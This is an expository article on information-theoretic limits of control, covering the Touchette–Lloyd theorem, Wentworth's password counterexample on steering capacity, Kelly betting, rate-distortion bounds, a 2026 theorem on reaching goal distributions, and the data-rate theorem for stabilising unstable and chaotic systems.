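The last column requires the blind maximum, which is 1 bit. A fixed guess such as 11111 merges two strings, 11111 and 00000, and leaves the others unchanged. Merging two possibilities can remove at most 1 bit, the information needed to tell them apart. A blind agent removes the full bit by guessing 11111 if the computer picks only between 00000 and 11111, with equal probability, because the final string is then always 00000.

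An agent that sees one, two or three digits removes less than 1 bit, so we can't use the theorem to distinguish it from a blind one. An agent that sees four digits removes 2.17 bits, which shows that it has at least 2.17 − 1 = 1.17 bits of information, though it actually has 4.

The table also shows that later digits can help more than earlier ones. The first digit lowers the final entropy by only 0.09 bits, while the fifth lowers it by 2.83. The theorem allows this because "one bit of control per bit of information" applies to the total, not to each bit separately. The total entropy removed can't exceed the blind maximum plus all the information the agent has.

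### Where the missing bits go

The proof contains two inequalities, and each accounts for part of the gap between 1.17 and 4 bits. Replacing H(Y | A) with H(Y) loses the information that the final string carries about the guess, which is 1.89 bits on average. For instance, anyone who sees the final string 10110 knows that the agent guessed 10111, because it saw the digits 1011 and added a one. An observer who also recorded the guesses could use H(Y | A), which is 0.94 bits, and conclude that the agent has at least 5 − 0.94 − 1 = 3.06 bits. But an observer with records of both the states and the guesses could calculate the mutual information directly and wouldn't need the theorem.

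The other 0.94 bits are missing because the agent's individual guesses remove less entropy than the blind maximum. When it guesses 10111, the true string is equally likely to be 10111 or 10110. The guess changes 10111 to 00000 but leaves 10110 as it is, so there are still two equally likely strings and the entropy hasn't fallen. Only the guess 00001 removes a full bit, because the true string is then either 00001 or 00000, and both end up as 00000.

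Some of the gap is unavoidable, because an agent could achieve the same result with less information. Suppose an agent enters the correct string when that string ends in 1, and otherwise enters a random string that ends in 1, which is always wrong. It succeeds and fails on the same strings as the agent that sees four digits, but its guesses carry only 2 bits of mutual information with the correct string. Given a guess, there is an even chance that it is right, and otherwise the correct string could be any of the 16 that end in 0, so 3 of the original 5 bits of uncertainty remain. Therefore, no theorem that uses only the strings before and after could prove that an agent with this record has more than 2 bits.

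### Scrambling the wrong guesses

The theorem is more informative when wrong guesses have worse results. Suppose a correct guess still gives 00000, but a wrong guess makes the computer replace the string with one of the other 31 strings at random.

The most a blind agent can reduce the entropy is now zero. If its fixed guess is right with probability p, the final string is 00000 with probability p and otherwise equally likely to be any of the other 31 strings. The starting string was the guessed one with the same probability p and otherwise one of 31 others, whose distribution can't be more uncertain than an even spread. The final entropy is therefore never below the starting entropy. A blind agent can leave the entropy unchanged, for example when the computer always picks the same string and the agent guesses it.

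If all 32 strings are equally likely, an agent that sees the first four digits is right half the time. It lowers the entropy from 5 bits to 3.48, so it must have at least 1.52 bits of information. This is somewhat better than the 1.17 bits from the forgiving version of the game.

An observer who can choose the starting distribution can do better still. Suppose the computer picks only from the 16 strings that end in 1, so the starting entropy is 4 bits. The agent fills in the last digit with a one as before, which is now always right, so the final entropy is zero. The agent has removed 4 bits, and a blind agent can remove none, so the theorem implies that the agent has at least 4 bits of information, which is all it has. In the forgiving game, the same test would imply only 3 bits.

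Mutual information depends on how the states are distributed as well as on the policy, so testing the same agent on a different range of situations can give a different figure. The agent that copies strings ending in 1 and otherwise guesses wrongly at random would also show 4 bits in this test, because it always copies the strings used. With all 32 strings equally likely, it would show only 2 bits.

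### Why the blind maximum covers every starting distribution

The theorem would be false if it compared a sighted agent with a blind agent that faces the same starting distribution, though that comparison seems fairer. The scrambling game gives a counterexample. When the computer picks from the 16 strings that end in 1, a blind agent does best by guessing a string that ends in 0, which is always wrong. The final string is then equally likely to be any of 31, so the entropy rises from 4 bits to 4.95, a reduction of −0.95 bits. Adding the sighted agent's 4 bits of information would give a limit of 3.05 bits, but the sighted agent removes 4.

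The sighted agent can exceed this limit because its information helps it in two ways. The agent knows which string the computer picked, which is worth 4 bits, and it can avoid triggering the scrambling, which would have added almost a bit of entropy. In the proof, each action acts on its own distribution, P(X | a), which here is a single known string. A fixed action can do much better from that narrow distribution than from the full one, so the blind maximum has to cover every distribution that an agent's information might produce. The simplest way to ensure this is to take the maximum over all distributions.

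Touchette examined a particle in a box with N possible positions, where a sighted controller seemed to remove more entropy than the theorem allows for some values of N. The violation disappeared once Touchette calculated the blind term according to its proper definition.

Under this definition, the blind maximum may be far more than a blind agent could achieve in practice. In the forgiving guessing game, the maximum is 1 bit, although a blind agent facing 32 equally likely strings removes only 0.06 bits. Adding a single powerful action can raise it further. If the computer had a reset button that turned any string into 00000, the blind maximum would be 5 bits and the theorem would imply nothing about any agent, even one that saw all five digits and never pressed the button. An observer who knew that the agent hadn't pressed the button could leave it out of the calculation, because the proof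 uses only the actions that the agent takes.

### Information that an agent wastes

The theorem limits how much an agent can do with its information, but the information may not help at all. An agent could see all five digits, flip every one and enter the result. Its guess determines the string, so the mutual information between them is 5 bits, the maximum. But the guess is always wrong, and in the forgiving game the final entropy stays at 5 bits, which is slightly worse than if the agent had entered 11111 every time without looking.

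Information can also be useless even to an agent that makes the best use of it. Suppose that in the exclusive-or game the hidden bit is 0 nine times in ten, and the agent has a sensor that is right nine times in ten. If the agent plays whatever the sensor shows, the outcome is 0 nine times in ten and has 0.47 bits of entropy. Always playing 0 gives the same result, so the sensor doesn't help, although its readings carry 0.21 bits of information about the hidden bit. When the sensor shows 0, the agent should play 0, as it would without the sensor. When the sensor shows 1, it is wrong as often as it is right, so both actions are equally good.

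In their 2004 paper, Touchette and Lloyd describe a case in which the agent can recover the loss. A controller tries to move a quantity to zero by measuring it and subtracting the measurement. Subtracting a fixed amount doesn't change the spread of possible values, so the blind maximum is zero. In the simplest version, the sensor reports only which of several equal intervals the value lies in. If the value could be anywhere on an 8 cm line and the intervals are 1 cm wide, the sensor supplies log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The controller subtracts the midpoint of the interval, which leaves an error spread over 1 cm instead of 8. It has therefore removed 3 bits, the most the theorem allows.

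Now suppose that the sensor adds random noise instead, and that the quantity and the noise both follow bell curves with the same variance. A reading then supplies half a bit of information. A controller that subtracts the full reading replaces the original error with an equally large error from the noise, so it removes no entropy. With the same information, a controller that subtracts only half the reading halves the variance and removes exactly half a bit. More generally, if the quantity has variance P and the noise has variance N, the right fraction to subtract is P/(P + N).

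Touchette and Lloyd also give a test for wasted information that applies when every action changes entropy by the same amount, as in the exclusive-or game. The agent gets full value from its information exactly when the outcome reveals nothing about which action the agent took. With the fair bit and a noisy sensor, the outcome is equally likely to be 0 whichever bit the agent played, so the agent gets full value. With the biased bit, an outcome of 1 makes it much more likely that the agent played 1. The outcome carries 0.21 bits of information about the action, the same amount that the agent wasted.

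### Only entropy, and only one step

The theorem measures control by entropy reduction, so it doesn't depend on which outcomes the agent brings about. It is also irrelevant to an agent that aims to increase uncertainty, such as a machine that shuffles cards. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that other applications may need other measures, such as the distance to a target distribution. Theorems about goals need separate proofs.

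The theorem also covers only one observation followed by one action, so *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* restates it as a limit on a single closed-loop action and treats repeated actions separately. Over many steps, we can no longer tell from the mutual information whether the agent has observed anything. In the tray game, suppose an agent without a sensor tosses a coin to choose a button and remembers which one it pressed. Its memory then carries one bit of information about where the ball is. If we applied the theorem to the next press, we would count this bit as if it came from a sensor.

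Touchette and Lloyd deal with this by conditioning every term on the controller's past actions, so that only newly gathered information counts. Taking ever shorter time steps then gives a version of the theorem for continuous processes, provided the rates it compares converge. They leave two topics to future work: controllers that remember, learn and adapt, and systems of many interacting parts.

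## Does each bit of knowledge allow at most one more bit of control?

The Touchette–Lloyd theorem limits the entropy an agent can remove to the blind maximum plus one bit for each bit of mutual information. So each bit of knowledge allows at most one more bit of control if control means the entropy removed beyond the blind maximum. The same claim is false for steering capacity and has no useful counterpart for expected utility.

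### A million bits behind a password

Wentworth once conjectured that if an agent observes k bits about the state before acting, its steering capacity rises by at most k bits. Steering capacity is the most an onlooker could learn about the agent's random goal by seeing the outcome. The exclusive-or game fits the conjecture, because seeing the hidden bit raises the agent's capacity from 0 bits to 1.

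Wentworth later found a counterexample, helped by several proposals from readers that almost worked. In it, a channel can carry a million-bit message but is locked with a random 50-bit password. The agent's action is a password guess and a message. The outcome is the message if the guess is right and a string of zeros if it is wrong.

A blind agent guesses correctly about once in 10¹⁵ tries, so its capacity is 1,000,000/2⁵⁰, or about a billionth of a bit. An agent that knows the password has a capacity of a million bits. Fifty bits of observation have therefore added almost a million bits of control. An agent that sees only part of the password falls in between:

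| Password digits seen | Chance of a right guess | Steering capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2⁵⁰ | 0.0000000009 |
| 20 | 1 in 2³⁰ | 0.0009 |
| 30 | 1 in 2²⁰ | 0.95 |
| 40 | 1 in 1,024 | 977 |
| 49 | 1 in 2 | 500,000 |
| 50 | certain | 1,000,000 |

Each extra digit doubles the chance of a right guess and so doubles the capacity. The last digit alone adds half a million bits.

The million bits come from the agent's goal, not the password. The agent has to write out the goal in full as the message, and the password only determines whether the message gets through.

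### Why the password doesn't break the entropy theorem

We can turn the password game into a test of the Touchette–Lloyd theorem by adding a memory that holds a million random bits. If the agent guesses the password correctly, its message overwrites the memory, which otherwise stays unchanged. The state consists of the password and the memory's contents, so it starts with 1,000,050 bits of entropy.

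An agent that knows the password can fill the memory with zeros every time, which removes a million bits. A blind agent facing the same random password removes about a billionth of a bit, which matches its steering capacity. So 50 bits of knowledge again make a difference of a million bits.

The theorem still holds because the blind maximum covers every starting distribution, including those in which the password is always the one the blind agent enters. From such a start, a blind agent overwrites the memory every time and removes a million bits, so the blind maximum is a million bits. The theorem therefore allows an agent with 50 bits of information to remove up to 1,000,050 bits.

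So an observer also can't use the theorem to infer what an agent knows here. Suppose we watch an agent clear the memory a thousand times in a row, with a new password each time. We would be certain that it knew the passwords. But it has removed no more than the blind maximum, so the theorem implies a minimum of zero information.

Wentworth's conjecture would be true but trivial if steering capacity were given the same generous baseline. Telling the onlooker the state can only help the onlooker work out the goal. And once the state is fixed and known, a blind agent built for that state can do anything a sighted agent can. A sighted agent's capacity therefore never exceeds the largest capacity a blind agent has in any single known state. In the password game, both capacities are a million bits.

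### How much a single bit can add

A smaller example shows the effect of one bit. The agent sends a 20-digit binary number through a channel. A fair hidden bit determines whether the channel lets through only even numbers or only odd numbers. If the number has the wrong parity, the outcome is zero.

A blind agent gets its number through half the time, so its capacity is 10 bits. An agent that sees the hidden bit can always choose a number with the right parity, and it has about half a million of these to choose from, so its capacity is 19 bits. One bit of observation therefore adds 9 bits of capacity. The gain is larger for longer numbers, because with n binary digits the capacity rises from n/2 to about n − 1.

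Readers of Wentworth's post guessed that one bit can at most double the capacity and add a little more. We can prove a limit of this form. Let C₀ be the blind capacity. Let c₀ and c₁ be the capacities the agent would have if everybody knew that the hidden bit was 0 or 1, respectively, and let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities of these two cases.

Suppose a blind agent always acts as if the hidden bit were 0. An onlooker who knew the hidden bit would learn at least p₀c₀ bits about the agent's action on average. Knowing one bit can't be worth more than one bit to the onlooker, so an onlooker without it still learns at least p₀c₀ − 1. Hence C₀ ≥ p₀c₀ − 1, and by the same argument C₀ ≥ p₁c₁ − 1. The sighted agent's capacity is at most p₀c₀ + p₁c₁, since telling the onlooker the hidden bit can only help. Adding the two inequalities gives:

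sighted capacity ≤ 2C₀ + 2

This limit is 22 bits in the parity game, where the true figure is 19, and 2 bits in the exclusive-or game, where the true figure is 1. For k hidden bits, the same argument gives a limit of 2ᵏ(C₀ + k). Control can therefore grow exponentially with the number of bits observed, as in the password game, but no faster.

### What the world must already contain

Passwords have this much leverage only because somebody built the lock. One reader similarly argued that a switch that selects between two very specific futures exerts only one bit of control, and that most of the work went into arranging the world so that only those two futures were possible.

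Another reader tried to work out what an agent must know besides the password. In the model, the world is a long tape of bits, and its laws are a series of logic gates acting on the tape. The gates are reversible, because the microscopic laws of physics don't destroy information. A lock in this world therefore can't overwrite anything, but it can swap one bit with another.

The simplest lock compares two bits and, if they match, swaps two others. It can be built from three Fredkin gates, each of which swaps two bits whenever a third bit is 1. It also needs two spare bits, one set to 0 and the other to 1, which it uses up. To describe a gate, we give the addresses of its three bits. On a tape of 2³⁰ bits (about a billion), each address takes 30 bits, so a full description of the lock takes 270 bits, which is a lot of knowledge for control over a single swap.

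How long a lock's description is, and whether it needs fuel, depends on the world's laws. If the world's basic gate handled four bits at a time, the lock would be a single gate that takes 120 bits to describe and needs no fuel. A lock that swaps a million bits would then need a million gates, and listing them all would take 120 million bits. But if the bits lie side by side, we can describe all the gates in 140 bits, as a loop with four starting addresses and a 20-bit length.

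So the agent can exert more bits of control than it needs to describe the laws, if the laws are regular enough to compress. The reader who proposed the model concluded that there is no general limit on how much control one bit of knowledge can give, but that the world must already contain the lock, the fuel and the regularity.

A critic of this conclusion argued that we should count all the agent's knowledge. A thief may need only 40 bits of login details to steal a rich player's account in an online game, but the login is of very little use to someone who doesn't know how the game works. The model's author agreed that knowledge of the rules matters, and that in uncompressed form it always exceeds the control it allows. But a thief doesn't need a copy of the game's source code. The dispute disappears if we separate knowledge of the state from knowledge of the laws. The 40 bits are knowledge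 of the state, and the laws are the rules of the game, which are the same for every account.

Ignorance of the laws also does more harm as time passes. In the tape model, each gate the agent doesn't know about may flip a bit that its plan relies on. If 1% of the gates on a billion-bit tape are unknown, then after about 74 billion gates the agent has lost track of half the bits it knew.

### Expected utility

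Most agents that interest us are trying to get good outcomes rather than predictable ones, so a version of the Touchette–Lloyd theorem for expected utility would be useful. We can write one by replacing the entropy removed with the utility gained, E[u(Y)] − E[u(X)], and defining the blind maximum as before, but the result is uninformative.

The gain is an average over the combinations of state and action that occur, so it can't exceed the largest gain from any single combination. Suppose that largest gain comes from taking action a* in state x*. A blind agent that always takes a*, in a world that always starts in x*, achieves this gain every time. No agent, with or without information, can therefore exceed the blind maximum, and adding a mutual information term only weakens the inequality.

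Suppose that in the exclusive-or game, the value 0 is worth one point and the value 1 is worth nothing. An agent that sees a fair hidden bit raises the average score by half a point, from ½ to 1. If the hidden bit is always 1, a blind agent gains a full point by always playing 1.

Entropy behaves differently because it isn't an average over states. Sorting the starting states by the agent's action lowers their average entropy by I(X;A), which is the information term in the theorem. Sorting them this way doesn't change their average utility, so it produces no corresponding term for utility.

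Information does help if both agents face the same starting distribution. A bit can't be worth a fixed number of units of utility, since the scale of utility is arbitrary, but we can still bound the value of information in two ways.

One limit arises because a blind agent can guess what it would have seen. Suppose that no payoff is negative and that a sighted agent bases its action on k binary digits. A blind agent could pick k digits at random and act as though it had observed them. It would be right once in 2ᵏ tries on average, so it would earn at least 1/2ᵏ of the sighted agent's average payoff. Seeing k digits can therefore multiply the expected payoff by at most 2ᵏ. A prize for opening the 50-bit lock reaches this limit, because each digit the agent sees doubles its chance of winning.

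This limit counts the digits the agent sees, and mutual information can be much lower than that count. If a sensor shows the whole password half the time and a random wrong one otherwise, an agent that enters whatever it shows opens the lock half the time. The agent's guess has only 24 bits of mutual information with the password, but the agent is 2⁴⁹ times as likely to succeed as a blind one.

The other limit does use mutual information. If the payoffs all lie within a range of R points, then:

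advantage over the best blind agent ≤ R √(½ ln 2 · I(X;A)) ≈ 0.59 R √I(X;A)

To see why, compare the agent with a blind agent that takes each action as often as the original does but ignores the state. The KL divergence between the two agents' joint distributions of state and action is I(X;A). When this divergence is small, Pinsker's inequality limits how much their average payoffs can differ.

Because of the square root, the first small amount of information can help the most per bit. Suppose a sensor reads a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and is correct 55% of the time. It supplies only 0.0072 bits of information, but in the exclusive-or game it raises the agent's success rate from 50% to 55%, almost exactly what the formula allows. A perfect sensor supplies a full bit and raises the success rate to 100%, so the weaker sensor gives a tenth of the benefit with less than 1% of the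 information.

### The least information that a task requires

Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory addresses the converse question. Given a source of random data and a limit on the average error, it gives the least mutual information that any reproduction of the data must have with the original. We can choose any measure of error. If we use the points an agent loses by taking a poor action, the theory gives the least information an agent needs for a given average score. It compares agents that face the same starting distribution, so it does not require a blind maximum.

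Suppose an agent has to name the face of a fair coin and is right 99% of the time. Once we know what the agent said, all that remains uncertain is whether it was right. This uncertainty is at most the entropy of an event with a probability of 1%, which is 0.08 bits. The coin had 1 bit of entropy to begin with, so the agent's answer must carry at least 0.92 bits of information about it. The same calculation gives the minimum for other levels of accuracy:

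| Accuracy | Least information (bits) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 55% | 0.007 |
| 75% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 99% | 0.92 |
| 100% | 1 |

Each percentage point closer to perfection takes more information than the one before. The last point takes 0.08 bits, about eleven times as much as the first five combined.

### Kelly's gambler

In one classic case, a bit of knowledge adds at most one bit of success. In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, studied a gambler who bets on a series of races and reinvests all the winnings. Each race multiplies the gambler's fortune by some factor, and Kelly measured success by the average base-2 logarithm of this factor, called the growth rate. A growth rate of 1 bit means that the fortune typically doubles with each race.

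Suppose horse x wins with probability p(x) and pays o(x) for each pound staked on it. A gambler who divides the whole fortune among the horses, with a fraction b(x) on each, has a growth rate of:

Σ p(x) log₂(b(x) o(x))

The best division is b(x) = p(x), which gives a growth rate of Σ p(x) log₂ o(x) − H(X). If the gambler receives a tip, S, before each race, the best bets match the probabilities given the tip, and H(X | S) replaces H(X). The odds term stays the same, so the growth rate rises by H(X) − H(X | S), which is the mutual information I(X;S). A gambler who misuses the tip gains less than this. A gambler who can hold money back when the odds are poor may also gain less than this from a tip, but cannot gain more.

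A gambler betting on a fair coin that pays double can't make their fortune grow without a tip. A tip that is right 99% of the time raises the growth rate to 0.92 bits per toss, the same number as in the table, so the fortune typically grows about 585-fold in ten tosses. With a tip that is right 55% of the time, the fortune grows by about 0.5% per toss.

The exchange is one for one because of the logarithm. In a fair lottery with 2⁵⁰ numbers, each binary digit of the winning number that a gambler learns doubles the winnings, just as each digit of the password doubled the steering capacity. The last digit therefore adds far more pounds than the first, but each adds exactly one bit to the growth rate, which is measured on a logarithmic scale.

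### Reaching a goal distribution

A theorem from August 2026 uses a logarithmic measure in the same way, but for agents with a goal. A research fellow at Dovetail Research, which works on agent foundations, published it as a forum post, not a peer-reviewed paper. The fellow reported making significant use of the AI models GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to help with the proofs.

The Touchette–Lloyd proof extends easily to agents that push outcomes away from a given distribution, since lowering entropy is the same as moving away from the uniform distribution. It is harder to extend to agents that push outcomes towards a goal, because the information term then appears with the opposite sign. The new theorem therefore compares the agent with a blind agent that faces the same starting distribution.

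For each state x, the goal is a distribution of outcomes Q(y | x), and the agent produces some distribution P(y | x). The agent's loss is the KL divergence of the goal from what the agent produces, averaged over the states:

L = Σ p(x) D(Q(· | x) ‖ P(· | x))

The order matters because, with the goal first, the loss is large if the agent makes a desired outcome rare and infinite if it makes that outcome impossible. If the goal is to succeed every time, the loss in each state is log₂(1/chance of success), so an agent that succeeds half the time in every state has a loss of 1 bit.

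Now imagine a shuffled version of the agent, which takes each action just as often but without regard to the state. The theorem says that:

L(shuffled) − L(agent) ≤ I(X;A) + c √L(agent)

The number c depends on how the states are distributed. The shuffled agent is blind, so its loss is at least that of the best blind agent. We can therefore replace L(shuffled) with the best blind loss, which an observer can calculate without knowing anything about the agent's policy.

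If the agent's own loss is zero, the correction disappears and the proof is short. The agent's outcomes then match the goal exactly in every state, so the shuffled agent's loss is just the average divergence between the two agents' outcomes. Both agents act through the same dynamics, and passing two distributions through the same process can't make them easier to tell apart. The divergence between their outcomes is therefore no larger than the divergence between their actions, which averages to I(X;A). It follows that:

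I(X;A) ≥ best blind loss

This works well for the password game. If the goal is to open the lock, a blind agent can do no better than guess at random, which gives a loss of log₂ 2⁵⁰ = 50 bits. An agent that always opens the lock must therefore have at least 50 bits of information about the password. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem implied a minimum of zero bits for the same behaviour.

### An imperfect agent and an umbrella

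An example from the post shows why the correction is necessary. Suppose it rains half the time. An agent can go out with an umbrella, go out without one or stay at home, and it succeeds only if it goes out with an umbrella when it rains or without one when it doesn't. A blind agent does best by tossing a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, which gives a loss of 1 bit. The agent we observe succeeds 99% of the time whether or not it rains, so its loss is log₂(1/0.99), or 0.0145 bits.

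Without the correction, the theorem would wrongly imply that the agent has at least 1 − 0.0145 = 0.9855 bits of information. An agent that always goes out and makes the wrong choice one time in a hundred has only 0.92 bits, as in the coin case, so the correction has to be at least 0.066 bits here. Working through the proof with these numbers gives a correction of about 0.22 bits and a guaranteed minimum of about 0.76 bits.

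The Touchette–Lloyd theorem implies nothing here about how much the agent must know. A blind agent that always stays at home always fails, so its outcome is perfectly predictable and it removes the full bit of entropy. The agent that succeeds 99% of the time removes only 0.92 bits. But this comparison is a little unfair to the older theorem. If an observer knew that the agent never stays at home, they could exclude that action, and the most entropy a blind agent could remove would fall to zero. The theorem would then imply that the agent needs at least 0.92 bits of knowledge, which is exactly right and better than the new theorem's figure.

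The correction grows quickly as the agent succeeds less often. At a 90% success rate, the same calculation guarantees only about 0.13 bits, although the true minimum is 0.53, and at 85% it guarantees nothing. For a simple goal like this one, rate-distortion theory gives the exact minimum at every success rate, so the new theorem is most useful for agents that almost always succeed.

### Six faults and five repairs

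The post's other main example is a service that can break down in six ways, with five possible repairs. Suppose that the six faults are equally likely and that the repairs work as follows:

| Repair | Faults it fixes |
|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 |
| B | 2 and 3 |
| C | 3 and 4 |
| D | 5 |
| E | 6 |

The agent always picks a repair that works. The best blind agent never uses repair B. It picks A and C a third of the time each, and D and E a sixth of the time each. It then has a one in three chance of fixing each of faults 1 to 4 and a one in six chance of fixing each of the others, for an average loss of 1.92 bits. An agent that never fails therefore needs at least 1.92 bits of information about the fault. This is also enough, since an agent that uses A for faults 1 and 2, C for 3 and 4, and D and E for the others has exactly 1.92 bits.

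The Touchette–Lloyd theorem gives a much lower minimum of 0.26 bits. The outcome is whether the service is running, so an agent that always succeeds removes all log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits of entropy. Suppose that fault 5 never occurs and the other five are equally likely. A blind agent that always tries repair D then fails every time, which removes log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. The minimum is the difference between these two amounts. It is low because a blind agent that reliably fails also removes entropy, as did the agent that stayed at home.

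In larger problems the best blind policy can be hard to find by hand, so the post includes an algorithm for it. The algorithm starts with all actions equally likely, then repeatedly raises the probability of actions that produce desired outcomes in the states where success is currently rare. It works for any goal whose desired outcomes in each state are all possible in that state. The fellow doesn't claim the algorithm is new, and astronomers have long used the same kind of procedure, called Richardson-Lucy, to sharpen blurred images.

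For the six faults, the algorithm starts with a loss of 1.99 bits, and one round reduces it to 1.95. No repair's probability rises by more than a factor of 1.25 in that round, so no blind policy can improve on the starting loss by more than log₂ 1.25 = 0.32 bits. The agent must therefore have at least 1.99 − 0.32 = 1.67 bits of information.

### Goals that call for variety

The theorem also covers agents that need to be unpredictable. The post gives the example of a poker player with a fairly strong hand, whose best strategy is to raise, call or fold with certain probabilities. A player who always did the same thing with that hand would be easy to exploit, yet a measure that rewards low entropy would score that player higher.

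In a simplified version, the player holds a strong or a weak hand with equal probability. The ideal player, whose loss is zero, raises 75% of the time with a strong hand and 25% of the time with a weak one, and folds otherwise. The best player who can't see the hand raises half the time and has a loss of 0.19 bits. Matching the ideal therefore takes at least 0.19 bits of information about the hand, which is exactly how much the ideal player's actions carry. The entropy is 1 bit before and after, so the Touchette–Lloyd theorem, which limits entropy reduction, doesn't show that the player needs any information.

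The baseline can be any agent that sees less than the one we are studying, such as one that has read the weather forecast but hasn't looked out of the window. The theorem then gives a minimum for how much information the studied agent's actions carry about the weather beyond what the forecast supplies.

A high success rate still doesn't show that an agent knows anything about the world if a blind agent could do as well. In another of the post's examples, an agent sorts pictures of cats and dogs, and one of its options is to accept an existing label. If the labels are right 99% of the time, a blind agent that always accepts them has a loss of only 0.0145 bits. By the theorem, an agent that sorts the pictures perfectly then needs only that much information, because whoever wrote the labels has already looked at the pictures.

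## What does control cost over time, in information and in energy?

The theorems so far concern one observation followed by one action, but many tasks continue indefinitely. Someone balancing a broom on their palm has to keep watching it, because any lean left over from one correction grows until the next. The information such an agent needs is therefore a rate, measured in bits per step. The laws of physics also imply that reusing the same memory takes energy.

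### The data-rate theorem

Suppose that a controller tries to keep a quantity x close to zero. Between one step and the next, the dynamics multiply x by a, the controller adds a correction u, and an unpredictable disturbance w shifts the result:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

If a is greater than 1, x grows without bound unless the controller intervenes. A sensor measures x and sends the controller R bits at every step.

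Before each message, the controller knows only that x lies in some range of width L. A message of R bits can distinguish at most 2ᴿ cases, so in the worst case it leaves a range at least L/2ᴿ wide. The correction moves this range without narrowing it, and the dynamics stretch it by a factor of a. If the disturbance can take any value in a range of width W, then at the next step x could be anywhere in a range of width:

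aL/2ᴿ + W

When a is 2ᴿ or more, this range grows without limit. When a is less than 2ᴿ, the range settles at a width of W/(1 − a/2ᴿ). Allowing for negative values of a, the controller can keep x bounded only if:

R > log₂|a|

This is the data-rate theorem for one variable. If a = 4, the controller needs more than 2 bits per step. With exactly 2 bits, each message cuts the range to a quarter and the dynamics stretch it back, so the disturbances add up. If the disturbance is 1 cm wide, 3 bits per step hold x within a range of 2 cm, and 4 bits hold it within 1.33 cm. No number of bits can bring the range below 1 cm, because the controller learns of each disturbance only after it happens.

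Sahai and Mitter give an example in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* in which one bit per step is enough to keep the state x bounded. Each step multiplies x by 3/2 and adds a disturbance between −½ and ½. The sensor reports only whether x is positive, and the controller subtracts 3/2 if it is and adds 3/2 if it isn't. If x starts between 0 and 2, the multiplication and disturbance put it between −½ and 3½, and the correction brings it back to between −2 and 2. The same holds by symmetry for negative values, so x never leaves that range. The theorem requires only log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.58 bits per step here.

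The theorem assumes that the uncertainty fills the range. Sahai and Mitter mention an exception in which a = 4 but the disturbance is always either −1 or 1. If the controller knows where x started, one bit per step is enough for it to identify the disturbance and cancel its effect completely.

Tatikonda and Mitter studied control at a fixed data rate with disturbances of limited size. Nair and Evans, also assuming a fixed rate, extended the theorem to disturbances that can be arbitrarily large, such as those that follow a bell curve. *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels* (Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2009) describes both results and extends them to links whose rate varies at random.

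The single-step theorem gives the same rate. With a fixed correction, the entropy of x rises by log₂|a| bits per step, so the largest entropy reduction possible without observing x is −log₂|a| bits. To keep the entropy constant, a controller must therefore gather at least log₂|a| bits about x at every step.

### Several directions, lost messages and tighter control

Most systems have more than one variable. A linear system stretches or shrinks its state by a certain factor in each of several directions, and mathematicians call these factors eigenvalues, λᵢ. The controller has to keep up with every direction that stretches:

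R > Σ log₂|λᵢ|, over all i with |λᵢ| > 1

Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg (2003), in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*, give this condition as necessary and sufficient, and credit it to Nair and Evans. If errors in three directions are multiplied by 4, 2 and ½ at each step, the controller needs more than 2 + 1 = 3 bits per step. The shrinking direction needs no bits, because errors there die out without control, but it doesn't reduce the number needed for the other two.

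A high average rate isn't enough if messages sometimes fail to arrive. Suppose each message is detailed enough to remove all uncertainty about x, but the link loses a fraction p of messages at random. Each loss multiplies the squared error by a², so the average squared error stays bounded only if p a² is less than 1. With a = 4, the link must lose fewer than one message in 16. If it loses one in ten, long runs of losses are rare, but the error grows so fast during them that the average squared error is still unbounded. Minero and colleagues derive this known threshold as a special case of their theorem.

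Sahai and Mitter conclude from similar cases that Shannon's capacity, the standard measure of how much a noisy link can carry, is too optimistic for control. Shannon's definition lets the receiver wait as long as necessary for a reliable message, but a controller's errors grow while it waits. They therefore define an "anytime capacity", which also accounts for how quickly the receiver's uncertainty about earlier bits falls. Part II of *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that each unstable direction needs its own reliable stream of bits.

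Keeping x bounded is also a modest aim. Malik, Kostina and Hassibi (2026), in *Rate-cost Trade-offs in H-infinity Control with Initial State Uncertainty*, asked how many bits per step are needed to guarantee a given level of performance. They measured cost by adding up the squared errors and squared corrections over time, dividing by the squared size of the initial error, and taking the worst case. Even a controller with perfect information has some minimum cost. For one variable with no disturbances after the start, they found that a controller already close to this minimum needs about one more bit per step each time it cuts the remaining gap to a quarter. When the performance target is loose, the controller needs only the usual log₂|a| bits per step.

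### Chaos, forecasting and feedback

A chaotic system also amplifies small errors, but its state stays within limits. In one of the simplest examples, x is a number between 0 and 1, and each step doubles it and drops the whole-number part. In binary, each step deletes the first digit after the point and moves the rest one place to the left. After 50 steps, the first digit is the one that started in 51st place.

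Suppose that a forecaster measures x once and wants to predict the first ten digits 50 steps later. This takes the first 60 digits of the starting value, which means measuring it to about one part in 10¹⁸. In general, predicting a chaotic system n steps ahead with k digits of accuracy takes roughly:

nΛ + k bits

Here Λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which the system stretches small errors, in bits per step. The number of bits needed grows linearly with the length of the forecast, but each extra bit requires the instrument to be twice as precise. For the doubling rule, Λ is 1, so making the instrument a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by only about ten steps.

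A controller that keeps observing needs just over one bit per step to hold the same system near a chosen value. Over 50 steps that comes to about 50 bits, which is not much less than the forecaster needs. But the controller can collect its bits one at a time with a coarse instrument, while the forecaster must have them all at the start.

Touchette and Lloyd tested these ideas in simulations of the logistic map, a standard model of chaos in which each step replaces x with r x(1 − x). With r fixed at 3.78, x jumps erratically and never settles. In one simulation, they left the map uncontrolled and started about 10,000 points in a very narrow interval. The entropy of their distribution rose by roughly the Lyapunov exponent per step until the points had spread out.

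The controller made small changes to r to push x towards 0.735, a value that the map leaves unchanged but near which small errors grow. After Touchette switched the controller on at step 150, the entropy stopped rising and stayed constant, even though each reading gave only the coarse cell containing x. In the ideal case, each reading supplies exactly as much information as the stretching would otherwise lose. The width of the band in which x moves then equals the uncertainty left by a reading times the factor by which the map stretches errors in one step.

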